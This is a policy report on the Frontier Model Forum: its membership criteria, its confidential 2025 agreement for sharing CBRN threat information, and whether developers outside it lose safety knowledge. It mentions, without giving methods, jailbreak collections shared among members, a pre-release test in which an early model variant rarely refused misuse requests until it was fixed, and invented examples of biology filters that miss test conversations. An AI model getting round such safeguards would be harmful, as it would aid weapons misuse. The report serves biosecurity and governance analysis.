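# Frontier Model Forum membership and closed industry channels for biological and nuclear threat information

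## What biosecurity threat information is and who holds it

The Frontier Model Forum (the Forum) is an industry-funded US non-profit with six members, all large AI developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They use it to work on safety practices and to exchange confidential information about threats to their models and about the models' dangerous capabilities. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons are among their main concerns. Many large developers also have private channels to the US government.

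An outside developer is any AI developer that is not a Frontier Model Forum member. Some release open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run or alter the model outside the developer's control. The question is whether the closed arrangements among the big laboratories keep outside developers from knowledge they need to obey the law and protect their models.

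In biology, useful and dangerous knowledge overlap. Advice that helps a student keep cells alive in a dish may also help someone who wants to grow something harmful. The safety concern is uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using an AI model compared with the tools they already have, such as a search engine or a textbook. Developers try to limit dangerous uplift mainly by training the model to refuse certain requests and by running classifiers, programs that label content, to flag conversations that may concern weapons. A classifier on the developer's own servers can't flag conversations with a copy of the model that someone else has downloaded.

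### Five kinds of information

"Threat information" covers several things that differ in how dangerous they are and in who has them. The examples below are invented and harmless.

| Kind | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat models | Worked-out accounts of who might cause harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would help | An amateur working alone will probably get stuck on hands-on skill before running out of things to read. |
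| Evaluation questions and results | Tests of what a model knows or can do in biology, and its scores | The new model answered 61 of 100 laboratory questions correctly; the old one answered 48. |
| Known weaknesses in safeguards | Findings that a refusal or a filter sometimes fails | Last week's filter missed 3 of 200 test conversations. |
| Detection tools | Classifiers, and the labelled examples that train them | A program passes a question about bread yeast without comment. |
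| Intelligence about real actors | Evidence about people, groups or states that want weapons or misuse models | An agency believes that a certain state has a weapons programme. |

Large AI laboratories write their own threat models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model's November release, has a section on biological and chemical threat modelling. The Frontier Model Forum pools some of this thinking. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes bi-monthly meetings where biosafety experts from inside and outside the member firms discuss threat models, evaluations, thresholds and safeguards.

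Evaluations are held more widely, because specialists outside the laboratories build many of them. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, made the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions, some with images, on practical problems in virus research. It was funded by the AI Safety Fund, which the Forum's founding companies and several philanthropists set up and the Forum now manages. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can get the questions without belonging to the Forum. Nemesys Insights, another grantee, wrote about 1,000 test prompts on bacterial threats. At the end of 2025 it was still withholding them until they could be reviewed for information hazards, the risks that arise from spreading true information.

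Other evaluation material stays with the laboratory that commissioned it. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a test built on 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public. OpenAI also invited two leading pandemic scientists to test whether open-ended questions would draw sensitive ideas from a version of the model without safeguards. The details stayed within the testing group, and OpenAI published only the experts' overall verdict that the model was weak at inventing new biological threats. An outside developer would need to find comparable experts to repeat the exercise on its own model.

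The first to know about a weakness in a model's safeguards are whoever finds it and whoever owns the model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a recent case. SecureBio received access to the model on 26 October 2026, three weeks before the public did. With OpenAI's separate classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused the requests in one misuse test, though earlier models had refused them. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new variant that refused them all. Versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout. SecureBio published its summary on 2 December, after the fix. Other developers probably lost little by the wait, since the flaw was in one company's model. They would benefit from an early warning about a weakness common to many models.

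Companies that run models as a service hold most of the detection tools. These tools are hard to make precise because harmful requests can look like ordinary research. For this reason, Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked, which protected against misuse but also turned away students and biologists. The company now offers one underlying model in two forms, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos is for organisations that apply and pass verification. A more precise classifier would let a company serve more customers, so companies have a commercial reason to keep a good one to themselves, apart from any worry about misuse.

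Governments hold most of the intelligence about real actors, and a little of it is public. The US Intelligence Community judged in its 2026 threat assessment, which Anthropic cites, that several states likely maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Companies that host their own models also learn something from watching how customers use them, and Anthropic and Google have published reports on malicious users, largely in cybersecurity. A developer that only releases weights can't watch its users this way because the models run on other people's machines, not because of any membership rule.

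### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. In its founding statement, the Forum welcomed other organisations developing frontier models and willing to collaborate on safety (Frontier Model Forum, 2023). Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's news list. Admission criteria include the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale.

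The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for trade associations and similar business groups. According to its website, it is funded by members' fees. Its operating revenue was $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. Chris Meserole is the executive director, under a board with one representative from each member. Most of the six board members listed in the annual report work in policy or public affairs at their companies. None represents a developer outside the Forum, a university or a government.

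The Forum has a policy against lobbying, but the term is hard to define. When the Forum launched, Mark Fagan, a lecturer in public policy at Harvard, told Fortune (2023) that any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking can count as lobbying. He predicted that lawmakers would treat the new body cautiously while relying on its expertise. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026) shows how hard it is to separate advice from lobbying. Speaking for the Forum before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in June 2026, Meserole said that he would refrain from advocating specific policy measures. He then advised policymakers to strengthen existing information-sharing channels instead of creating new ones, because trusted relationships work faster than new institutions. The advice may well be sound, but it also favours the Forum, since the existing channels he described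 include the Forum's own, which rests on an agreement its members signed in March 2025.

The Forum says its mandate is to facilitate information sharing among government, academia, civil society and industry, a wider group than its members. It distinguished this from mandatory incident reporting in its slides for NIST's workshop *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting, which requires a company to formally notify an authority after something has gone wrong. A developer outside the Forum can therefore file a legally required report without it, but might still need knowledge that circulates there to recognise what to report.

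### How large the biological risk is thought to be

Who holds the information matters little unless AI models give would-be attackers real help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial, is the best direct test of this so far. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience and were given eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. They worked without human guidance on five tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.

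Only 4 of 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) and 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%) finished the core sequence of three tasks, a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, but it fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the fact and estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a lower chance with AI) to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they did not finish. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

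The trial offers only limited reassurance. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people succeeded in either group that, by their calculation, the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core sequence. The participants were beginners with four hours of training in using mid-2025 models, which are now well over a year old. The Forum helped fund the trial and, like the philanthropic funder Sentinel Bio, had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but the funders had no authority over the design. The result is public, so at least some of the research the Forum funds reaches non-members.

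The laboratories themselves are more worried about newer models. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A CB-2 model could stand in for the rare experts whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic placed Mythos 5 at CB-1 and below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

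It did so again in November for Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the decision and quoted some of the evidence. Teams of scientists worked with the model on hard research problems, and independent graders estimated that reproducing their reports without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier Anthropic model. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz doubted that such tests would warn of a sudden jump, and complained that Anthropic had not made clear what score would have crossed the threshold. MCNAIR, which reviewed the September decision from public evidence, noted that it depended on evaluations that need a lot of human labour. This is also a problem for smaller developers, who would have to recruit and pay the people involved.

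OpenAI rates biological and chemical capability on its own scale, which includes High and, above it, Critical. It treated its GPT-5.6 models as High in July, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave both GPT-6.2 models the same rating in November. SecureBio independently tested the stronger GPT-6.2 model and found mixed changes from earlier models, with no distinct increase in biology capability.

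These judgements do not contradict the trial, because they concern models a year newer and, in part, skilled teams instead of beginners. They are also precautionary. A company that treats a model as CB-1 or High has decided that it should have strong safeguards, which takes less evidence than finding that the model has made attacks more likely. If an outside developer's model is about as capable as the best of mid-2025, the trial suggests modest uplift for novices. If the model is close to the best of late 2026, the developer faces the same worries as Anthropic and OpenAI and probably employs fewer biologists.

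### The claim of exclusion, and a test for it

Six rich companies exchange confidential warnings about CBRN risks. Meserole told Congress that many frontier developers also have their own voluntary channels to the US government, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models under voluntary agreements. The case against this arrangement is that companies outside these circles learn what to look for and which defences fail later than insiders do, or not at all. Yet the public will expect outsiders' models to be safe, and legislators may write rules with insiders' practices in mind. On this view, the closed channel is a barrier to competition even if everyone in it cares only about safety, and it leaves the public less safe wherever outsiders' models are capable enough to be dangerous.

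There is something to this. But being outside a channel does not by itself show that a developer has lost anything it needs. A developer is shut out in a way that matters only if four things are true of the particular piece of information:

1. The developer needs it, either to meet a legal duty or to build a safeguard that works. Information that would merely be interesting, or would save some time, does not count.
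2. The closed channel actually holds it. Much of what a laboratory knows never leaves the laboratory, and fellow members may lack it too.
3. No other route to it exists at a cost the developer can bear. Published research, a specialist evaluator or a government body may offer the same thing or a good substitute.
4. The barrier is the membership rule. If the information is too dangerous to spread widely, or if the developer has made it useless or unobtainable by its own choices, for instance by releasing weights that it can no longer monitor, then admission to the Forum is not what stands in the way.

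The Virology Capabilities Test might be what an outside developer needs, but it does not qualify under the test above because safety teams can get it without joining anything. OpenAI's record of what two pandemic scientists drew out of its model does not qualify either, because it has stayed within the testing group and OpenAI withholds the details on the grounds that publishing them could itself be a risk. A warning passed among the six members about a weakness that their models share with everyone else's would be a much stronger candidate. Outsiders cannot easily establish whether such warnings circulate, because the members' exchanges are confidential.

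## Who can join the Frontier Model Forum

For now, a developer joins the Forum's confidential exchange by becoming a member. The parties to the 2025 information-sharing agreement are the member firms, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page. The Forum publishes its entry requirements, which on paper are less strict than its list of six very large companies suggests, but it publishes very little about how it applies them.

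### The criteria

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, as it stood in June 2025, sets five requirements.

An applicant must give evidence that it has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. This is easier to meet than the original requirement. Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the four founders' joint announcement of July 2023, opened membership to organisations that develop *and* deploy such models. A cloud company that mainly runs other firms' models could now qualify. A company whose first frontier model is still in training could apparently qualify too, because the Frontier Model Forum said when Amazon and Meta joined that every member had to show it was "actively building toward or deploying" frontier models.

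An applicant must also publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. This is probably the easiest requirement to meet, since a small team can write the guidelines and borrow from those that larger companies have published. Acknowledging the risks may be harder than writing the guidelines for a developer that has been telling legislators the dangers are exaggerated.

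The applicant must also have processes for assessing the safety of its models throughout their lifecycle, and those processes must be able to delay or suspend a deployment. The Forum does not ask for an example of a release that the company stopped. Open-weight developers can meet this requirement only in part, because they can withhold weights but can't suspend a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Nearly all of their review therefore has to happen before release.

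The applicant must also show that it supports AI safety research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society. A developer that releases open weights lets outside researchers test its model without asking permission, but the criteria leave unclear whether the Forum would accept that as support or would expect grants and contracts.

Finally, members commit to taking part in the Forum's workshops and activities and to paying towards its safety efforts for at least three years. The Forum does not publish its fees, but a reasonable guess from its accounts is a flat fee of about $500,000 a year, or $1.5 million over the minimum term. Its operating revenue of $3 million in the 2025 financial year comes to $500,000 for each of the six members. The $2 million of the year before comes to the same sum for each of the four founders, but only if Amazon and Meta,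 which joined partway through 2024, began paying the following year. According to Siviq, a website that republishes US tax filings, the Forum had exactly $500,000 in accounts receivable (money owed to it) at the end of its first year. These figures would also fit other arrangements, such as fees that vary with a company's size. If the guess is roughly right, a well-funded start-up could afford to join, while a university group or a small non-profit would struggle.

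The page gives an email address for applications but no information about who decides, whether existing members vote, how long a decision takes or whether the Forum has ever refused an applicant.

### The 12-month definition

How hard the first requirement is to meet depends on the meaning of "frontier model". In the 2023 announcement, Google and the other founders defined frontier models as large-scale models that exceed the capabilities of "the most advanced existing models" and can perform a wide variety of tasks. Taken literally, that would admit only companies whose models outperform all existing ones. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives the scores on one widely used index on 23 October 2026: 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 55 for Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 53 each for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. By that index, the flagship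 models of two founding members, OpenAI and Google, would not have met the definition that day.

By September 2024 the Forum had adopted its current definition of a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The comparison can use either a range of ordinary performance benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities. The Forum says it deliberately made the definition broader than the current state of the art to include more organisations able to contribute.

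A new model therefore competes with last year's best models, and the best open-weight models clear this 12-month bar easily. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds when a publicly available closed model first reached the score of each leading open-weight model on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best American one was Amazon's Ergo. The oldest closed model to match Kimi's score was 93 days old, and the oldest to match Ergo's was 177 days old.

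The same figures show when each model will stop meeting this standard. Ergo's score equals one that Claude Fable 5 reached around 9 June 2026, so once Fable 5 has been in wide use for a year, Ergo will no longer outperform every model that has been in wide use that long.

| Model | Score | Closed model that first reached it | Days behind on 3 December 2026 | Clears the 12-month bar until about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
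| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 | 1 September 2027 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 177 | 9 June 2027 |

In general, a model keeps its frontier status for 12 months minus its lag at release. A developer six months behind has to release a better model about every six months to keep a qualifying one, and a developer more than a year behind never has one, no matter how often it releases models. The Forum also has not said publicly whether it would expel a member that fell behind.

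Other measurements also put the best open-weight models well inside the limit. Epoch AI, a research group, puts their average lag since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months, based on how long a task models can complete. But *How far behind are open models?*, which compares results on 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to public questions. With a gap of 8 to 10 months, even the leading open-weight developer would have a qualifying model for only two to four months after each release.

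These figures cover only the leading open models. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which measures the same kind of gap up to mid-2026, tracked 324 open models, and 23 of them beat every earlier open model. The widest gap for any of those 23 was 9.8 months, so all of them would have qualified on release, though many of the other 301 presumably would not have.

The term "general-purpose" also excludes laboratories that build only specialised biological models, such as those for designing proteins, however powerful the models are. These laboratories matter for biosecurity, and the Forum is interested in such models. Its *Publications* page lists a July 2026 brief on what happens when AI agents use them.

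### Two admissions in three years

When the Forum launched, Futurism pointed out that Meta and Elon Musk's new company, xAI, were missing. Some commentators thought the founders had excluded Meta because it gave its model weights away. But Meta joined, along with Amazon, on 20 May 2024, ten months after the launch and a month after it had released the weights of Llama 3.

No company seems to have joined since Amazon and Meta. Meserole named the same six firms to Congress in June 2026, the Forum's list of announcements in September showed no later admissions, and no news of a seventh member had appeared by early December. The public record is consistent with the Forum turning companies away, with few applying, or with those that enquire losing interest when they hear the terms.

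### How five outside developers measure up

The table applies the criteria to real companies. "Known" means that a published document or score shows whether the company meets the criterion, and "inferred" means a reasonable guess from what the company is and does. A developer with a question mark may well have the policy or process concerned.

| Developer | Frontier ability | Published risk guidelines | Reviews that can stop a release | Support for outside research | Three years of fees and participation |
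|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Inferred: yes | Known: yes | ? | ? | Inferred: affordable |
| Nvidia | Inferred: yes, on resources | ? | ? | ? | Inferred: affordable |
| Mistral | Inferred: yes | ? | ? | ? | Inferred: probably affordable |
| Moonshot | Known: yes | ? | ? | ? | Inferred: probably affordable, but legally difficult |
| Allen Institute for AI | Inferred: doubtful | ? | ? | Inferred: yes | Inferred: a serious expense |

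xAI, which makes the Grok models, is the most obvious missing member. xAI (2026) has published a framework, in force since 30 June, for reducing significant risks from models that it calls frontier models itself. An earlier version, xAI (2025), discussed bioterrorism among its risk scenarios and named the Forum's published best practices, such as its red-teaming protocols, as one of its reference points. (Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses.) So xAI already uses what the Forum publishes. Nothing in the criteria explains why it is not a member, and it may simply never have applied.

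Nvidia has the money and the computing expertise. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) notes that it also develops its own open-weight models, called Nemotron, and releases much of their training data. It is less certain whether any Nemotron model outperforms all rival models that are a year old, but the Forum asks for the expertise and resources to build or deploy frontier models, and Nvidia seems to have both.

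The best evidence on Mistral, a French company, comes from a competitor. *Introducing Amazon Ergo* (Amazon, 2026) compares Amazon's new model with several others, including Mistral Large 4 and Claude Opus 4.8. Mistral's model scored 59.1 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, and Opus 4.8 scored 60.1. Mistral's model did better on AutomationBench-AA, a test of AI agents, scoring 57.8 to Opus 4.8's 45.6, but worse on a set of science tasks, scoring 3.1 to 9.0. Opus 4.8 is less than a year old, since its predecessor, Opus 4.6, was still among the leading models at the start of 2026. A model roughly level with Opus 4.8 probably beats most or all of the models in use in December 2025.

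Moonshot has the strongest claim on capability, but the law may be its main problem. The criteria don't mention nationality, but all six members are American. In testimony to Congress, Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what security information companies may exchange under antitrust and export control law. Meserole also described foreign rivals as a threat, because they can train models on the outputs of American ones without copying the safeguards, and because anyone can misuse such models once they are openly released. Given this view, the Forum is unlikely to send confidential warnings to a Chinese open-weight developer, whatever the developer's safety record.

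The criteria themselves probably exclude only one of the five, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). It releases its OLMo models with their training data and code, which helps independent researchers. But no OLMo model is among the seven open-weight models in Amazon's DeepSWE comparison, which is weak evidence that OLMo is not close to the frontier. The fee, if it is half a million dollars a year, would also be hard for a non-profit to justify when the money could pay for research.

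### Small is not the same as open-weight

The ability and money requirements make it harder for small developers to join, but the criteria don't count open weights against an applicant. At least three of the six members release open weights: Amazon with Ergo, Meta with its Llama models and now Muse Spark Open, and OpenAI with gpt-oss in August 2025. A small company that keeps its weights to itself has the same trouble getting in as Ai2. People who worry about the Forum often speak of "smaller and open-weight developers" as one group, although the criteria affect the two differently.

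Membership also doesn't depend on the quality of a company's open models. Mistral Large 4 outscored Meta's Muse Spark Open on every test for which Amazon showed both, including 39.4 against 28.1 on a set of tasks drawn from Amazon's own businesses. Meta qualifies because of its large resources and its other models.

Amazon, Meta and OpenAI can take a confidential warning into account before they publish weights, but an open-weight developer outside the Forum can't. So open-weight developers outside the Forum have reason to complain, but open-weight developers as a class do not. If useful warnings do circulate, the outsiders who lose most are those about to publish weights, because downloaded copies, unlike a hosted model, can't be patched afterwards.

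### Should incumbents control the door?

A good reason to keep a group like this small is that each new recipient of a secret adds a chance of a leak. If, for illustration, each company had a 1% chance of leaking something serious in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 6% with six companies and 26% with thirty. A leaked method for getting past safeguards could work on every model that shares the weakness, so a newcomer's carelessness could harm the other members.

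Members also have to share information, not only receive it. A company with a very large number of users sees many more attempted misuses than one with a few thousand, so it has more to report. If most members only listened, the few who supplied warnings would have less reason to continue. Requiring a working review process also makes sense, because a company that can't delay a release gains little from learning that it should.

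The main objection to the present arrangement is that competitors may judge applicants. The Forum's board seems likely to decide on admissions, though this is not public. If it does, an application from Mistral would go to a board on which Amazon has a seat, while Amazon advertises Ergo with charts that rank it above Mistral's model. Amazon's representative might be fair, but "proven ability" and a "track record of safety" leave a lot to judgement. A rejected company would have no published reasons to dispute and no independent body to appeal to.

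In 2023 the founders of the Frontier Model Forum promised to set up an advisory board within months, with members from diverse backgrounds and perspectives. A year later the Forum still described the board as a plan, saying it would be global and include leaders from academia and civil society. By September 2026 the Forum no longer mentioned the board when describing its governance. The board would have put people without a competing product in a position to ask about admissions, though it might not have had a say in them.

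No public evidence shows that the existing members have abused their position, and some evidence suggests they have not. They admitted Meta, a direct rival with a different approach to releasing models, and they replaced a definition that almost no outsider could meet with one that several can. The secrecy about procedure is harder to defend. Publishing a fee scale, a description of who votes and a yearly count of applications and refusals would not help anyone build a weapon, and it would let outsiders tell whether the Forum turns companies away or few apply.

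A more basic problem is that the 12-month test compares a model with other models, while its biological danger depends on its own capabilities. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 at CB-1, the lower of its two danger thresholds, in June 2026. A developer 13 months behind Anthropic would reach that level in July 2027. Its model would need the same strong safeguards but would not meet the Forum's definition of a frontier model, because Mythos 5 would by then be more than a year old. The rule sensibly selects the companies that face new dangers first, but as capabilities spread, it excludes a growing number of companies that face the same dangers later, usually with less money and fewer specialists.

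## What members share under the 2025 agreement

Members of the Frontier Model Forum have warned one another about weaknesses in their safeguards, and developers outside the Forum might need some of those warnings too. The Forum has confirmed this sharing only in general terms, without disclosing how many of the warnings concern biology or how much difference they made.

Members share information under a voluntary agreement that all of them signed in March 2025. Experts and lawyers from the member firms had spent about a year settling its scope and legal protections, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Before the agreement, the Forum notified researchers doing similar work at the other firms after Anthropic published several jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) and OpenAI published reports on people misusing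 its models. Outsiders could read those publications too, with at most a short delay. Under the agreement, members can also share findings they never intend to publish.

The agreement is separate from Forum membership, at least formally. Meserole described it to Congress as a "side agreement" that all members are party to. A company could therefore sign it without joining the Forum, if the Forum and its members allowed it.

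### Three categories of information

Members can share an item only if it belongs to one of three categories. The biological examples in the last column are invented.

| Category | Definition | The Forum's examples | What it might include in biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that may compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended functioning | Jailbreaks, inputs designed to mislead a model, poisoned training data | A filter misses some questions that it should stop |
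| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a frontier model or to manipulate it | Possible attackers, routes of attack, technical signs of an intrusion | A customer keeps trying to get round a biology filter |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | Abilities relevant to CBRN weapons, offensive cyberattacks, autonomous action by models | A new model scores unexpectedly well on laboratory questions |

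The Forum uses "threats" to mean only threats to the models. Evidence that a group wants a biological weapon would qualify only if the group also targeted a model, for example by trying to get around its safeguards. Governments hold most of the intelligence about such groups, so those outside the Forum probably miss little of it.

The 2025 agreement has no separate category for detection tools, but members could still exchange them while discussing weaknesses. Anthropic said in 2025 that it would share its approach to a nuclear classifier with the Forum.

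The agreement is also limited to risks unique to frontier AI. It doesn't cover a security flaw in a company's ordinary office software. It presumably also excludes biosecurity problems unrelated to AI, such as a DNA supplier that doesn't check its customers.

### Nine permitted uses

A member that receives information may use it only for certain purposes. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief on information sharing lists nine.

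| Permitted use | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Get better at spotting threats and learning who is behind them |
| Safe development of models | Adjust safety training, for instance by generating artificial examples to close a known gap |
| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for particular threats |
| Model evaluations | Improve safety tests, including automated benchmarks and red-teaming |
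| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Advance research and help make independent evaluations possible |
| Safety guidance development | Inform internal policies, governance frameworks and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Get better at noticing odd behaviour, unauthorised access or possible misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in its own systems |

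Nearly every entry in the Forum's list restricts use of the shared information to safety and security. A member may not use a rival's disclosure to make its own model better at biology or to win the rival's customers. In practice, safety and commercial uses can overlap. A more precise biology filter also brings in customers, so a company may profit from shared information while keeping to the rules.

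The list does not mention passing information on. If a member learns of a flaw through the channel and notices that an outsider's open-weight model has the same flaw, then going by the list alone, the member could not simply warn the outsider. The full agreement may contain more on this.

The entry on safety guidance bears most directly on the claim of exclusion, because it allows members to use shared information in their compliance procedures. If a law requires developers to assess whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, a member can compare its assessment with what five other companies have chosen to reveal about theirs. Members have an advantage over outside developers, who can't make this comparison, but that doesn't show that anyone needs the information to comply. A duty to run tests and publish the results would require much less inside knowledge than a duty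 to match the best safeguards in the industry.

Receiving a warning can also burden a company, because it can no longer claim it did not know about the flaw. In its brief, the Forum recommends designing such channels so that taking part does not accidentally trigger a duty to report to regulators. Otherwise, it argues, companies will limit what they share.

### One warning from discovery to use

The companies and numbers in this example are invented. The details of who checks what are also invented, because the Forum has not published its procedure.

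1. A tester at Company A finds that the company's biology filter misses 60 of 1,000 test conversations, all for the same reason. The questions are harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones.
2. Company A fixes its filter and considers whether to tell the other members. It is free to keep quiet.
3. A lawyer at Company A confirms that the finding counts as a vulnerability. The lawyer takes out customers' names, the date of the company's next release and anything else with commercial value to a rival.
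4. Company A sends a description of the flaw and the 60 conversations through the Forum's confidential system.
5. Safety engineers at Company B try the same kind of test on their own filter, which misses 45 of 1,000. The permitted use here is vulnerability assessments.
6. The engineers retrain the filter until it misses only 3. This is the main benefit of the warning, and it falls under safeguards. They also add the conversations to the tests that every new model must pass, which falls under model evaluations.
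7. Company B's compliance staff write the new test into the company's risk procedures, under safety guidance development.

Company C, an outside developer, has a filter that misses 50 of 1,000. It will learn of the flaw only if it finds it itself or someone publishes it. Being told about the flaw would help Company C if it runs its model as a service, but would help much less if it only releases weights, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter.

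An open-weight developer would probably gain more from a warning about capabilities. If it learned that models of a certain strength had begun to give real help with dangerous work, it might test more carefully before release, remove some material from the training data, or withhold the weights.

### Confidentiality, property and antitrust

A company that tells five competitors about a flaw in its own product risks embarrassment, and a leak could give attackers a working method. The test questions and filters are also valuable property. The Forum says it has built legal and technical arrangements that keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but it has not described them in any detail. Outsiders can't tell who at Company B may see the 60 conversations, how long the company may keep them or what happens to a member that breaks the rules.

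Sharing information raises antitrust concerns because the members compete with one another. US law forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts can treat an exchange of sensitive commercial information as evidence of such an agreement. Rivals who know one another's prices, costs and release dates can coordinate without openly agreeing to. Safety discussions can reveal this kind of information by accident. For example, an engineer who mentions that a new filter won't be ready before March may have given away the launch date of the model that depends on it. A short list of categories and uses lets lawyers settle in advance what members may share, and it helps the members show that they are not meeting to limit competition.

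The Forum also argues for a narrow scope on practical grounds, saying that well-defined topics bring together the teams that build the fixes and that a broad mandate can overwhelm people with material they can't use. This seems right, and it would be a good reason to keep the scope narrow even without antitrust law.

Neither argument helps much in deciding how many companies should take part. A closed membership can also create its own antitrust problem. In 1945 the US Supreme Court ruled against the Associated Press, a news agency owned by its member newspapers, over bylaws that made it hard for members' competitors to join. An AI developer outside the Forum would have a weaker case, because newspapers sold the agency's news, whereas nobody has shown that developers need the Forum's warnings to compete. The Forum can also cite the danger of leaks. But keeping competitors out will be harder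 to justify as the shared information becomes more valuable.

In June 2026, Meserole asked Congress for guidance on export controls as well as antitrust law. Export controls can restrict sending technical information abroad or sharing it with foreign nationals in the United States. Meserole also wanted to know how agencies would treat sensitive information that companies give them voluntarily, including when the public might see it. In a footnote to the written version, Meserole added that guidance on the copying of models would be "especially valuable". Clear answers could also help outsiders, since legal uncertainty gives the Forum a defensible reason to exclude them.

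### What the members have exchanged

The fullest public account is the Frontier Model Forum's progress update of 16 February 2026, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. It reports that members have shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, and it mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum added in its May brief that the shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

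The Forum also announced in its February update that it had used the agreement to develop resources for handling dual-use prompts in cybersecurity and biology, meaning requests that an honest researcher and an attacker might word identically. The resources are documents on emerging practices for model outputs, which presumably cover how much a model should say in reply, and evaluation datasets, which a developer could use to test how its model handles such prompts. Anthropic's near-total block on biology queries at the launch of Fable 5 shows how much developers need this help.

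The Forum said it aimed to share more about these resources later in 2026. Neither the documents nor the datasets were on its list of publications in September. Some may never appear there, because the Forum also plans to circulate tools it considers too sensitive to publish. It has a separate scheme that sorts biological evaluation results into public, trusted and private tiers. The Forum does publish some joint work. Its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a method for comparing how dangerous different jailbreaks are, but covers only cyber threats. Anyone may comment on it until 21 December 2026.

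The Forum's resources on biology prompts are the best candidate so far for information that outsiders need and can't get. Any developer trying to build sensible refusals could use them, though a developer without them would not be missing much if specialists outside the Forum offered something equally good. The danger of spreading the material is a fair reason not to publish it, but the Forum evidently trusts safety staff at six very large companies with it. A vetted team at a seventh company would add little risk, so it lacks access because its employer isn't a member.

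### What outsiders cannot check

Neither the text of the agreement nor the volume of sharing is public. The Frontier Model Forum's annual report of December 2025 has one page on the subject, which describes the three categories but contains no figures. The Forum's statements are consistent with either two biology warnings a year or two hundred, and the case for letting outsiders in would be far stronger with two hundred. It is also unclear whether all six members contribute or a few supply nearly everything.

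The Forum claims that the channel has led to concrete improvements, but it runs the channel and hopes to expand it, and it has not published an example of a safeguard that became measurably better. The claim may well be true, since engineers at rival companies would be unlikely to keep working on joint datasets that didn't help them. But it is weak evidence of how much an outside developer has lost by being excluded.

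### Sharing information about copied models

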